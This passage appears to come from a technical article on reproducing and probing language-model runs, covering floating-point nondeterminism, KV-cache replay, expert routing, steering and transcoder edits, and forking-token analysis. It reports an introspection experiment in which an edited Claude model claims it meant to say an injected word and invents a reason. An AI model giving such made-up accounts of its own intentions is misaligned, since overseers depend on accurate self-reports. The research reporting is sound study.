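This works because flips are rare. When Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests first alone and then together with others, hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference. In another test, more than half of the requests needed no correction. In the example with eleven requests, one of which needed exact results, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second instead of 415. When all requests needed exact results, the server regenerated up to 11% of the tokens, depending on the texts. MarginGate, another method from 2026, checks only positions with a small margin. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, it still had to check 18.6% of positions to make the output of Llama-3.1-8B fully reproducible.

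Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's own method trains the model for larger margins, which avoids checks during generation but does not guarantee identical output. The share of texts that changed with the batch size fell only from 53.8% to 38.1%, and training on mathematics problems did not reduce differences on programming problems. The method also produces a different model, which is a more basic drawback when the aim is to study an existing one.

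### Do cached and recomputed runs always diverge?

In the results so far, small errors occasionally flip a token. This fits poorly with Chodavarapu and Xu's comparison of cached and uncached FP16 runs, in which the mean KL was above 10 and the texts differed in all 31,500 pairs. Cached and uncached generation correspond closely to resuming and re-feeding, so if rounding caused differences this large, re-feeding would be useless for research.

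The alignment rule accounts for the high KL after the first different token, but not for the fact that the texts differ in every pair, usually from the first generated token. The paper's own controlled test makes that hard to attribute to rounding. In that test, about 1.15% of tokens flipped with LLaMA-2. If each token had this chance of flipping, independently of the others, about 23% of the runs would still be identical after 128 tokens, and only about one in a hundred would differ at the first token. (If the 1.15% refers to whole runs instead, even more of them should be identical.)

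Chodavarapu and Xu also report that prefill gave identical internal states with and without the cache. The first generated token depends only on those states, so greedy decoding should choose the same token in both runs. Even if they started counting one token later, only one step of cached computation would have happened before the outputs differed.

The internal states support the same conclusion. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning perpendicular. At an early decode step, the similarity between the cached and uncached vectors in the lowest layer was 0.49 for LLaMA-2 and 0.015 for Mistral. The paper puts the relative rounding error of a sum at about 0.036%, and an error of that size in a vector would leave the similarity above 0.9999999. We would expect a value near zero if the two runs were processing different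 tokens at that position.

Accuracy is another warning sign, because the cached runs scored higher in eight of nine conditions, for example 6.6% against 2.0% for Mistral with greedy decoding. A mistake in the uncached runs would explain this more easily than a systematic direction in rounding, which is how Chodavarapu and Xu interpret it. Possible mistakes include wrong position numbers, a wrong attention mask or different handling of the prompt, but their paper contains no test that could distinguish between these. There is no obvious reason why rounding would favour correct answers, and in Du and colleagues' comparison of two formats, it helped almost exactly as often as it hurt. The most plausible explanation is therefore a difference in set-up that made the texts diverge almost immediately.

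Even the controlled test's mean KL of about 0.11 may come mostly from comparing different texts. If the KL was about 11 at the 1.1% of positions where the tokens differed and almost zero everywhere else, the average would be 0.12. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report those positions separately. It would also explain why Yang and colleagues found a far smaller value.

In the controlled test, with 600 problems per model, switching to FP32 reduced the KL to about 0.000000025, and no token changed. This shows that generating with the cache and recomputing the prefix are the same calculation apart from rounding. Wrong position numbers or a wrong mask would have caused differences in FP32 too, so the controlled test probably had no such mistake. But the test doesn't explain the larger figures, because its FP16 runs didn't reproduce them. The paper's figure of more than eight orders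 of magnitude for the FP32 reduction comes from dividing the KL above 10 in the other experiment by the FP32 value in the controlled test. Within the controlled test, FP32 reduced the KL by a factor of about four to five million. To settle what caused the larger figures, someone would have to re-score one fixed text with and without the cache, in both FP16 and FP32, using the code from the larger experiment.

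### Models that switch between experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a component called the router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. In an ordinary ("dense") model, a small rounding error stays small until two candidate tokens are nearly tied and the error changes which one is chosen. In a mixture of experts, the error can also change which experts process a token when their scores are nearly tied.

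Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They generated solutions to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in one program and re-scored the same tokens in another. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Such switches are normal, and most have little effect on the output. The KL divergence between the programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probability at least doubled or halved were rare in both models, but about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

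Ma and colleagues then recorded which experts the first program used and made the second program use the same ones. The KL fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the switches caused most of the extra difference. Researchers can apply the same fix by saving the choice of experts with the token IDs and reusing it in the replay. But the comparison was between two different programs, so it doesn't show how many experts switch when only the batch size changes.

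*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the effect of batch size directly but did not record which experts were used. Across several batch arrangements, one prompt gave one distinct text with the dense Qwen3-8B, two each with the dense Qwen3-14B and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B, and between three and four with gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture of experts. The models differ in size and the prompts were not all the same, so these counts can't show whether using experts makes the output vary more. The 80 texts about Feynman also came from a mixture of experts, and Thinking Machines Lab did not run a dense model of similar size for comparison.

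Changes in expert routing may matter most when the disturbance is small. Felicio compressed two mixture-of-experts models and measured how many token flips disappeared when the compressed models kept the original routers' scores. Routing changes accounted for 7% to 15% of the flips with compression to 4 bits, and 48% to 66% with milder compression to 8 bits. Some of the routing changes at 8 bits may have come from exact ties between experts. Rounding differences between two runs are usually smaller still, but Felicio did not test those.

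Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the meaning of the text a model generates. In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adds up the outputs of six experts for each token. Zhu tried all 720 possible orders of addition at one layer for one token, with everything else up to that point unchanged. For one prompt, these orders produced 10 or 11 different continuations, depending on how the program rounded the running total. For a Chinese prompt about a friend's phone call, many of the orders led to news of layoffs and others to news of hiring.

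These results come from rounding methods that Zhu introduced for the experiment, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. With a method that matched the model's normal software, changing the order never changed the text in 192 tests.

Exact integer arithmetic would keep both the chosen experts and the tokens the same between runs, because adding integers gives the same result in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that runs models this way, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, and chooses the same experts on every machine. Like FP32, integer arithmetic makes new runs reproducible but cannot recreate a run that used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

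### Does fixed arithmetic hide the model's variability?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic inference altogether. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, they argue that a language model represents a distribution over many possible texts, and that insisting on one output per prompt hides the model's uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare but dangerous answers. They tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks and on reworded versions of the same questions. For each question, they compared one greedy answer with the majority answer among ten samples. On the reworded questions, Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with majority answers, compared with 79% to 82% with greedy answers.

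This is a good reason not to rely on a single greedy run. It isn't evidence against fixing the arithmetic, because the experiment compared two ways of choosing tokens, not ordinary and batch-invariant kernels. Part of the benefit may also come from taking a majority vote. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging and some kinds of training, and object mainly to making them the default.

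A researcher can fix the arithmetic and still sample as many continuations as they like. Gond and colleagues use a sampling method from SGLang that adds a random number to each token's logit and chooses the token with the highest total:

$$y=\arg\max_v\left(\frac{z_v}{\tau}+g_v\right),\qquad g_v=-\log(-\log u_v)$$

Each *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the seed. With this formula for *g*, every token has exactly its softmax probability of being chosen, so a hundred seeds give a hundred draws from the model's distribution. Reusing a seed keeps the random numbers the same, but a rounding error can still change the result when two of these totals are nearly equal. Batch-invariant kernels keep the logits the same too, so the draw can be repeated.

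Leaving the arithmetic unfixed is also a poor way to measure the model's uncertainty. In the Feynman test, 992 of 1,000 greedy runs chose "Queens", but that split depends on how the server grouped the requests and could be different on another day, so it doesn't measure the probability the model gave "Queens". The two options may have been almost equally likely, with most batch sizes happening to favour the same one. A researcher can find out how likely each option was by reading the probabilities at that token or sampling from them.

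## Does the saved state hold anything that the text does not?

Resuming from a saved cache gives the same state as re-feeding the text, apart from rounding. Anyone with the model and the prefix can compute that state, so it adds no independent information. But it can hold results that the text doesn't show. For example, "Three plus four is" determines a sum without showing it. While processing "is", the model may compute that the sum is seven, and perhaps already that seven is odd, and store traces of both in the keys and values, where later tokens can use them. Only experiments on the state itself can show whether the model does this.

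### Rebuilding the cache with no error

The vector that a transformer's layers read and update for each token is called the residual stream. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested whether the cache holds anything beyond it. They used the formulas for keys and values given earlier, with two details added:

$$k_p=R_p\,W_k\,\bar{x}_p,\qquad v_p=W_v\,\bar{x}_p$$

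Here *x̄* is the residual vector at position *p* after the layer has rescaled it to a standard size, and *R* is a rotation that encodes the position. They ran six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, recorded the residual vectors entering each layer, and calculated the keys and values from them. In every ordinary attention layer, the results matched the cached keys and values exactly, even when they changed the number format.

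This is compatible with the rounding differences between replays. The test starts from the residual vectors that the run produced and repeats a few operations in the same order, so it rounds at the same points. Re-feeding recomputes those vectors through all the layers below, where the order of addition can change. When it does, the new cache is an exact function of slightly different vectors.

The keys did not match in the 29 sliding-window layers of Gemma 3-4B, although the values did. Qasim and colleagues attribute this to positions in these layers being counted from the start of the window. But their test prompt had only 24 tokens and should fit in one window, in which case there would be no error under their formula. They may have applied the wrong rotation for these layers. In another test, each of the six models, including Gemma, generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without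 it under greedy decoding.

They also replaced all the residual vectors for "What language is spoken in France?" with those for "What is the capital of Australia?" at one layer and let the small model SmolLM2-135M continue. It answered "Canberra", and the KL divergence from an ordinary run on the Australian question was zero, whichever layer they chose. This had to happen because the swap left nothing of the question about France, so the result only checks that the software works. The residual vectors in turn depend only on the tokens, as the layer-by-layer argument showed earlier.

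Zhang's test of a stored cache supports the same conclusion, provided the software stores the numbers exactly. The continuation from the stored cache matched the one from a fresh prefill for 24 tokens. But when Zhang compressed the cache of a 692-token text to 8 bits per number, halving its size, only 16 of the next 32 greedy tokens matched. Researchers who save states for later comparison should therefore not compress them.

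"The text" also has to mean the whole prefix, including any hidden instructions from the company that runs the model. In *RelayCaching*, Geng, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the cache entries for a passage when one agent wrote it and when another agent received it after different text. In Mistral-7B the keys were nearly the same, but the values pointed in somewhat different directions, mainly in the middle layers and at a small number of tokens, some of them near the start of the passage. Someone who compares the cache with only the model's answer might therefore find information that the answer doesn't contain because it came from the prompt.

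### Hidden from which reader?

Whether a result in the state is hidden from a reader also depends on how well the reader can interpret the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads internal vectors, to predict whether a model would answer a logic question correctly. The probe used only vectors from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded cases where those tokens already stated an answer. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe scored the correct one higher 75.8% of the time. Scoring answers by the probabilities of the tokens the model had written gave 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

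Much of the information the probe found in the state was also available outside it. DeBERTa, a separate language model that Kirin trained to make the same prediction from the text alone, reached 77.0%. On a second set of questions, the token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the number of proof steps, did about as well as the probe. A person reading those 48 tokens might still have missed that information.

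A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. A researcher has to test that by changing the state while keeping the text so far the same, and seeing whether the later text changes.

### A rhyme word before the line is written

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with rhyming poems in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for a couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". With greedy decoding, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have chosen "rabbit" only at the end, as a word that fit the sentence and rhymed, or chosen it first and written the line to lead up to it.

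To find out, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the parts of each layer that process tokens separately and expresses their activity as features. Many of its 30 million features have a recognisable meaning, and only a few are active at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then edited the state by weakening the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthening a "green" feature from another poem. They made this edit at one token at a time and measured the probability of a different last word. The edit had an effect only at the newline. Comparing tokens also serves as a control, since an edit that merely disrupted the model should have had some effect elsewhere.

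The edits also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Weakening "rabbit" replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". When the model rewrote the whole line, with 500 samples for each edit, it used a different sentence structure that led to the new ending. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time.

The 70% figure comes from injecting a feature at the newline, which shows that a feature there can determine the ending. It doesn't show that the model normally puts one there. Weakening the features that were already active is better evidence for that, because this changed both the ending and the words before it.

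It is less clear how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model had not yet selected one. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter, and they chose the published examples from these successes.

### Why the newline result doesn't carry over to small models

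Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried similar edits on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and in each the edit worked at only one position. That position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Edits at the newline had no effect.

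An edit at the last token can most easily change the next word, whatever the edit contains. Jacopin confirmed this with randomly chosen features, which also had their largest effect there, although in the two combinations with a strong effect, theirs was at least a hundred times smaller than the rhyme feature's. A sweep over positions can therefore find the one with the most direct route to the output, which may not be where the model settled on a word. Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), called the last token the "planning site" and presented the result as a replication, but a correction in July 2026 withdrew that part of the claim.

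An edit at the newline might need more generated text to take effect, so Jacopin also ended the prompt there and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. The edit strongly affected the next token but no later ones.

In a final test without features, Jacopin copied the newline's entire residual vector, at every layer, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This is good evidence that the newline alone doesn't determine the rhyme in these models, but it doesn't rule out that they prepare the rhyme elsewhere. The rhyming word in the previous line still had its original cache entries, and the model could have drawn on those directly.

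Jacopin treats the result as a limit on the Anthropic finding, not a refutation. Jacopin used much smaller models. Lindsey and colleagues chose features by working backwards from the word the model had written, whereas Jacopin looked for features that directly raise the probability of a rhyme word. That search could miss a plan that the model stores in another form.

Model size could explain the difference. According to Jacopin, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argued that it appears as models grow. Method matters too, since *What's the Plan?* (2026) changed the rhymes of many models with simpler edits. More generally, better pretraining may help models reason without writing the reasoning down.

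### A concept inserted before a prefilled word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) uses another kind of edit to test whether a model's later answers depend on its earlier state. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

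Lindsey then ran the same conversation again, but added a vector for "bread" to the residual stream at positions before the filled-in word. To make the vector, he recorded the model's activity *x* on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity on the same prompt with other words:

$$c_{\text{bread}}=x_{\text{bread}}-\operatorname{mean}_w(x_w),\qquad x'=x+s\,c_{\text{bread}}$$

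The number *s* sets the strength of the edit. With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 could reply that it had meant to say "bread" and make up a reason. The text up to its reply was identical in both runs, so the different reply must have come from the edited state.

He repeated this with 50 random sentence-word pairs, and another model judged whether each reply called the word an accident. Such replies became significantly less common when he made the edit in a particular range of layers, with the largest effect slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed larger drops than the other models. Lindsey also ran three controls. He injected vectors for unrelated concepts to check that the content of the vector mattered. He added the matching vector during the later question instead, which did not have a similar effect. He also asked the model to copy out the original sentence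 to check that the edit had not overwritten it.

These controls make it hard to explain the result as a general push towards saying "yes", because the model's reply depended on whether the matching concept was present before the word. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking its earlier "intentions", but a simpler mechanism might explain the result. If the model only estimates how well "bread" fits the conversation, any trace of bread in the earlier vectors would raise that estimate, whether or not the trace represents an intention.

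In a different test from the same paper, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the injection layer and strength that worked best, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

### Restarting partway through a token

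In all these experiments, the researcher changes the state and lets the model compute everything that follows. A researcher who wants to try many changes at one layer would save time by starting from that layer. The KV cache alone doesn't allow this, because it stores each layer's keys and values but not the residual vectors that the next layer takes as input.

Kirin solved this for Ouro-RLTT, a looped model. Its 48 layers process each token four times, with the output of each loop entering the next, so the cache has 192 entries per token. Kirin processes the prompt once and saves the residual vectors at a chosen layer and loop. Each branch adds its own small disturbance to the saved vectors, computes only the remaining layers of that loop and the later loops, and then generates text with its own copy of the cache. Depending on where the branch starts, this avoids 13% to 88% of the layer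 computations for the prompt.

Kirin first checked that restarting the model did not itself change the results. A branch without a disturbance matched the original run bit for bit during prefill, and to within rounding during decode. Disturbed branches that started from the saved vectors also matched a full recomputation with the same disturbance, in all 192 entries and in the text. Any larger difference between branches therefore comes from the disturbance, not from the restart.

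The disturbances rarely changed the score. Kirin used them in a search over 48 tasks, where each branch could split again at later layers. Of 3,406 new branches, 92.8% ended with the same score as the branch they came from, 3.9% did better and 3.3% did worse. In a separate trial on four tasks, ordinary sampling found a correct answer in 75% of cases and sampling from disturbed branches in 61%. Four tasks are too few to show that branching is worse, but the trial provides no evidence that it helps.

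The intermediate state may still be important despite these results. Kirin suggests that the disturbances may have been too small. A model can also be insensitive to most changes and very sensitive to a few, as the "green" feature shows.

### What an edit can show, and when it misleads

Suppose a researcher replaces "seven" with "eight" and the model then writes "even" instead of "odd". The model may have computed that eight is even when it processed "eight", stored the result there, and used it later, or it may have computed this only when it was about to write the word. Replacing the text can't distinguish these possibilities, because it changes both the number and everything the model computes from it. The researcher can instead leave "seven" in the text and edit only a stored feature for "odd" at that position. If the model now writes "even", the stored feature had an effect of its own.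 Edits can also test whether the saved state represents a word such as "rabbit" before the word appears in the text, when there is nothing to replace.

The disadvantage of adding a vector is that the edited state will almost never exactly match one that real text would produce. New text always leads to a state the model can reach, since the model computes the state from the tokens. The model's response to an edited state may therefore reflect how it handles unusual input more than what it normally does.

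Several of the experiments show signs of this. One poem in the Anthropic study began with a line ending in "light", and after the "green" injection the next line ended in "verdant green". The edit controlled the last word but broke the rhyme, which a plan for a couplet should preserve. In another experiment in that study, the researchers had to set features to six times their usual activity to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms. In Jacopin's tests, the rhyme features were inactive at the last token before the edit. The edit's success shows what those features can do when someone activates them, but not that the model was using them.

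Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's injected-thought test with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models detected that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Part of an edit's effect could therefore come from its being unusual rather than from its content. Injecting an unrelated concept at the same strength, as Lindsey did with the filled-in words, helps separate the two.

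Copying vectors from another real run, as Jacopin did at the newline, avoids having to choose an arbitrary strength. But the combination can still be unnatural, because the newline's vectors come from one poem and those of the surrounding words from another. Copying the vectors at every position, as in the test with Canberra, removes this mismatch but is the same as running the other prompt, so the researcher has to accept some mismatch to learn which part of the state matters. Repeating an edit at several strengths is therefore worthwhile, because an edit that works only when a feature is far more active than in any ordinary text is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

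## How much can a single token change the outcome?

Editing a model's internal state can produce a state that no text would lead to. Replacing a token avoids this problem if the model might well have written the new token itself. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tried such replacements at every position of a text and compared the final answers. They were looking for forking tokens, where a likely alternative would have led to a very different outcome.

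### Forking Paths Analysis step by step

The model first writes a base text by greedy decoding, while the software records the most likely tokens at each position. At every position, the researchers take each token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and append it to the base text so far. The model writes 30 continuations from each of these prefixes, and a second model extracts the final answers. Two averages summarise them:

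$$o_{t,w}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}R\big(x_{<t},\,w,\,x^{(s)}_{>t}\big),\qquad o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

Here *x*<sub><*t*</sub> is the base text before position *t*, *w* is the token tried there, and *x*<sup>(*s*)</sup> is one of the *S* continuations. *R* is a list with a 1 for the answer that the continuation gave and a 0 for every other answer. So *o*<sub>*t*,*w*</sub> gives the share of each answer after token *w*, and *o*<sub>*t*</sub>, the outcome distribution at position *t*, averages these shares over the tokens the model might write there. (The paper's formula also weights each continuation by its own probability. That is correct for a sum over all possible continuations, but in a random sample the likely ones already appear more often.)

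Suppose the model has written "Three plus four is" and gives "seven" a probability of 0.8 and "eight" 0.2. After "seven", the model calls the number odd in all 30 continuations. After "eight", it calls the number even in 27 continuations, and in the other three it corrects the sum and calls the number odd. The outcome distribution at this position is 0.82 for odd and 0.18 for even. Once "seven" is in the text, the probability of odd is 1, so writing "seven" shifted the distribution by 0.18.

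The shift could not have been larger than 0.2. The average at this position already includes the continuations after "seven" with a weight of 0.8, so only the remaining 0.2 can change. In general, writing a token can change the outcome distribution by at most one minus the token's probability, measured in total variation. If a token has a probability of 0.99, writing it can shift the distribution by at most 0.01.

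### Finding the abrupt shifts

To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each outcome distribution to its distance from the first one:

$$y_t=\lVert o_t-o_0\rVert_2$$

This is the square root of the summed squared differences. A change-point model then divides the resulting curve into stretches and fits a straight line to each. The lines may slope, which allows for gradual drift, and they may jump from one stretch to the next. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a probability for each possible number of jumps *m* and for a jump at each token. Bigelow and colleagues count a text as having a change point if

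$$\frac{p(m\ge 1\mid y)}{p(m=0\mid y)}>9$$

They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but as written it is the odds, given the data, that the curve has a jump. The threshold of 9 therefore means a probability of at least 90%.

A complete reversal can leave the distance from the start unchanged. If three answers are equally likely at first, a distribution with all its probability on A and one with all its probability on B are both 0.82 away from it, so a switch from A to B would leave the curve flat. The change-point model also produced false alarms in texts where little happened, because it rescales each curve, which magnifies tiny changes. Bigelow and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding random noise and adjusting a setting by hand. They chose this distance measure because its results best matched the jumps they could see in the curves. The number of change points they report therefore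 depends partly on their judgement.

Change points show what happened along the text that the model actually wrote. A second test, the survival analysis, asks how likely the model was to leave that text for a different outcome. At each position, the hazard *h* is the total probability of the alternatives whose outcome distribution lies more than a distance ε from that of the base token *w*\*. The survival rate *S* is the chance of avoiding all such alternatives up to position *t*:

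$$h(t)=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert o_{t,w}-o_{t,w^*}\rVert_2>\varepsilon\big],\qquad S(t)=\prod_{t'\le t}\big(1-h(t')\big)$$

The paper prints *S* as one minus the product of the hazards, but its falling curves fit the formula given here. Small hazards add up, so if every token has a 1% chance of diverting the text, the survival rate after 150 tokens is 22%. The main results use ε = 0.6. At that value, an alternative token in a two-answer question counts if it shifts the probability of an answer by more than 0.42.

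### What happened in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
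| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With 30 texts, a share of 30% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so most differences between tasks are uncertain.

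The clearest example comes from a HotpotQA question that first required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. When Bigelow and colleagues sampled 300 complete responses, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. She was also the most likely outcome at the start of the greedy text, at about 40%. At token 34, the greedy text named the actress as Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and almost every continuation from there gave Mia Sara as the answer. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" produced completely different outcomes. The model later stated, also falsely, that Sara had appeared in the film in question, but the answer was already settled by then. If asked for its confidence at the end, the model would have reported being nearly certain of Mia Sara, although Robin Tunney was the more likely answer at the start.

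Many of the other change points are less surprising. In LastLetter, the distribution often stayed spread out until the model wrote the answer, which settled the outcome. In a physics question from MMLU, the shift came when the model wrote "9.8" as its result. The model had assigned a 54% probability to "9" and 29% to "8", the first digit of the correct option, 8.9.

Forks at punctuation are harder to explain. In one GSM8K problem, the most common answer was $3,528 when the token after "weekly consumption" was an opening bracket and $504 when it was "by". The correct answer was 21. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from Llama-3.2-3B, including a comma after "There are 4 friends" that led to a solution that left out the birthday host. The paper presents its three selected problems only as illustrations.

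A low survival rate does not mean that most new runs would give a different answer. In CoinFlip, the mean survival rate was 0.20, even though GPT-3.5's answer was usually certain from the first token and resampling rarely changed it. The formula multiplies the hazards along one fixed text, as if the model returned to that text after every harmless alternative. In a real run, the model would soon write a harmless alternative and continue with a different text, which has its own hazards.

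Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forks occur because the model sampled an unlikely token. They found a slight correlation in the opposite direction, with many change points at very likely tokens. A very likely token can't shift the outcome much, so the change-point model must have placed some of these shifts at the wrong token or detected a shift where there was only noise.

### How much of this is noise, and do newer models fork?

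If an answer's true share is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 0.09, so neighbouring positions often seem to differ when they don't. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore sampled 1,000 continuations per candidate token for two questions. The outcome distribution became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp jumps remained. The difference between separate groups of *S* continuations shrank in proportion to 1/√*S*, as expected for random draws from a fixed distribution. Most tokens therefore have little effect on the answer, and most small jumps in a curve estimated from few samples are noise.

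They then tested Llama-3-8B and a small reasoning model on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations at each point. They analyzed larger forks in 35 questions with a jump above 0.15 in total variation and 21 with a jump above 0.20. With 200 continuations, chance can produce a jump of 0.15 somewhere in a long text whose answer is uncertain, but is unlikely to produce one of 0.20.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, included models from 2025, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, among the seven they tested. None had more than 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems, and the researchers sampled 64 continuations after every token to estimate the chance *p* of a correct answer. They called a token a cliff if this chance fell by more than

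$$0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{t-1}(1-p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{64}}$$

Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 had at least one cliff. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a 7 instead of a 3 while factoring 1,092 into primes, and most continuations from that point failed.

To confirm the effect, Ko and colleagues took the incorrect solutions that contained a cliff and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it. New samples matter because a token can look like a cliff through unlucky draws alone, and those would not repeat.

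Even so, many individual cliffs are probably false alarms. If the chance of success stays at 0.5, each token still has about a 0.3% chance of crossing the threshold, so a 300-token text would have 0.8 false cliffs on average. In Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliffs were at tokens to which the model gave a probability above 99%, and such tokens can lower the chance of success by at most 0.01. Ko and colleagues found more of these "deterministic" cliffs in larger models. Sampling error seems a better explanation than their suggestion that errors become less random as models grow.

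Such tokens made up 69% of the whole text for Qwen3-8B. If false alarms are equally likely at every token, a rough estimate is that about 70% of the model's cliffs are false (48 divided by 69). The same calculation gives about a third for Llama-3.1-8B. False alarms would also explain why training on deterministic cliffs improved accuracy less than training on the others.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen models and found that instruction-tuned versions changed their leading answer less often than base versions and settled on an answer earlier. Instruction tuning may therefore make forks rarer. But the study used only 16 continuations at each point. With so few, two answers with true shares of 55% and 45% appear in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The base models spread their probability over more answers, so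 chance alone would make their leading answer change more often.

### Cost and the alternatives left out

A text of 200 tokens with an average of 1.5 candidates per position requires 9,000 continuations, at 30 per candidate. If the continuations average 100 tokens, the model generates 900,000 tokens. This is close to the figure Bigelow and colleagues report for GPT-3.5, which is a million tokens per text, at a cost of about $2. A longer text has both more positions and longer continuations, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the length. It would exceed two billion for 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so researchers usually resample long reasoning sentence by sentence.

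*Forking Fast* cut the number of generated tokens to an eighth, with a small increase in error, by testing only every few tokens and pooling the answers from neighbouring positions, except across a detected fork. The savings are smallest around forks, where precision matters most. Pooling was slightly worse than using the raw counts at the largest forks, and testing every 16 tokens instead of every four more than doubled the error around forks.

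Finding positions where the model is uncertain about the next token would take far less computation than resampling. But that uncertainty may not affect the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example where the probability was split between "company" and "company's". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which chooses branching points by the model's confidence, found that 83% of them fell inside or just after a key reasoning step on one set of competition problems. Even at those points, resampling is needed to show whether the choice of token changes the answer.

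Forking Paths Analysis also ignores alternative tokens with a probability below 5%. Bigelow and colleagues wanted forks that the model is likely to sample, since inserting an absurd word such as "coconut" could change the course of almost any text. This cut-off makes the method less suitable for studying rare outcomes. If a harmful answer always begins with a token of 1% probability, the method will never find it, even though a long text may contain hundreds of positions where such a token could be sampled. Each branch also requires feeding the prefix through the model again, which introduces a small error.

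### Can hidden states predict the outcome distribution?

A probe might replace sampling thousands of continuations if the model's internal state already reflects where the text could go. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution of Llama-3.2-3B from its residual vector at each token. On ten algebra questions, the best probe had an error (KL divergence) of 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for treating all answers as equally likely.

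To find out how much of this information was in the text, they ran the same text through another model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes on its vectors. These probes had an error of 0.19, so a different model could extract most of the necessary information from the text. Llama's state may have contained something more, but Gemma is also smaller and may have extracted less from the text. In Kirin's experiment, a language model given only the text did as well as the probe.

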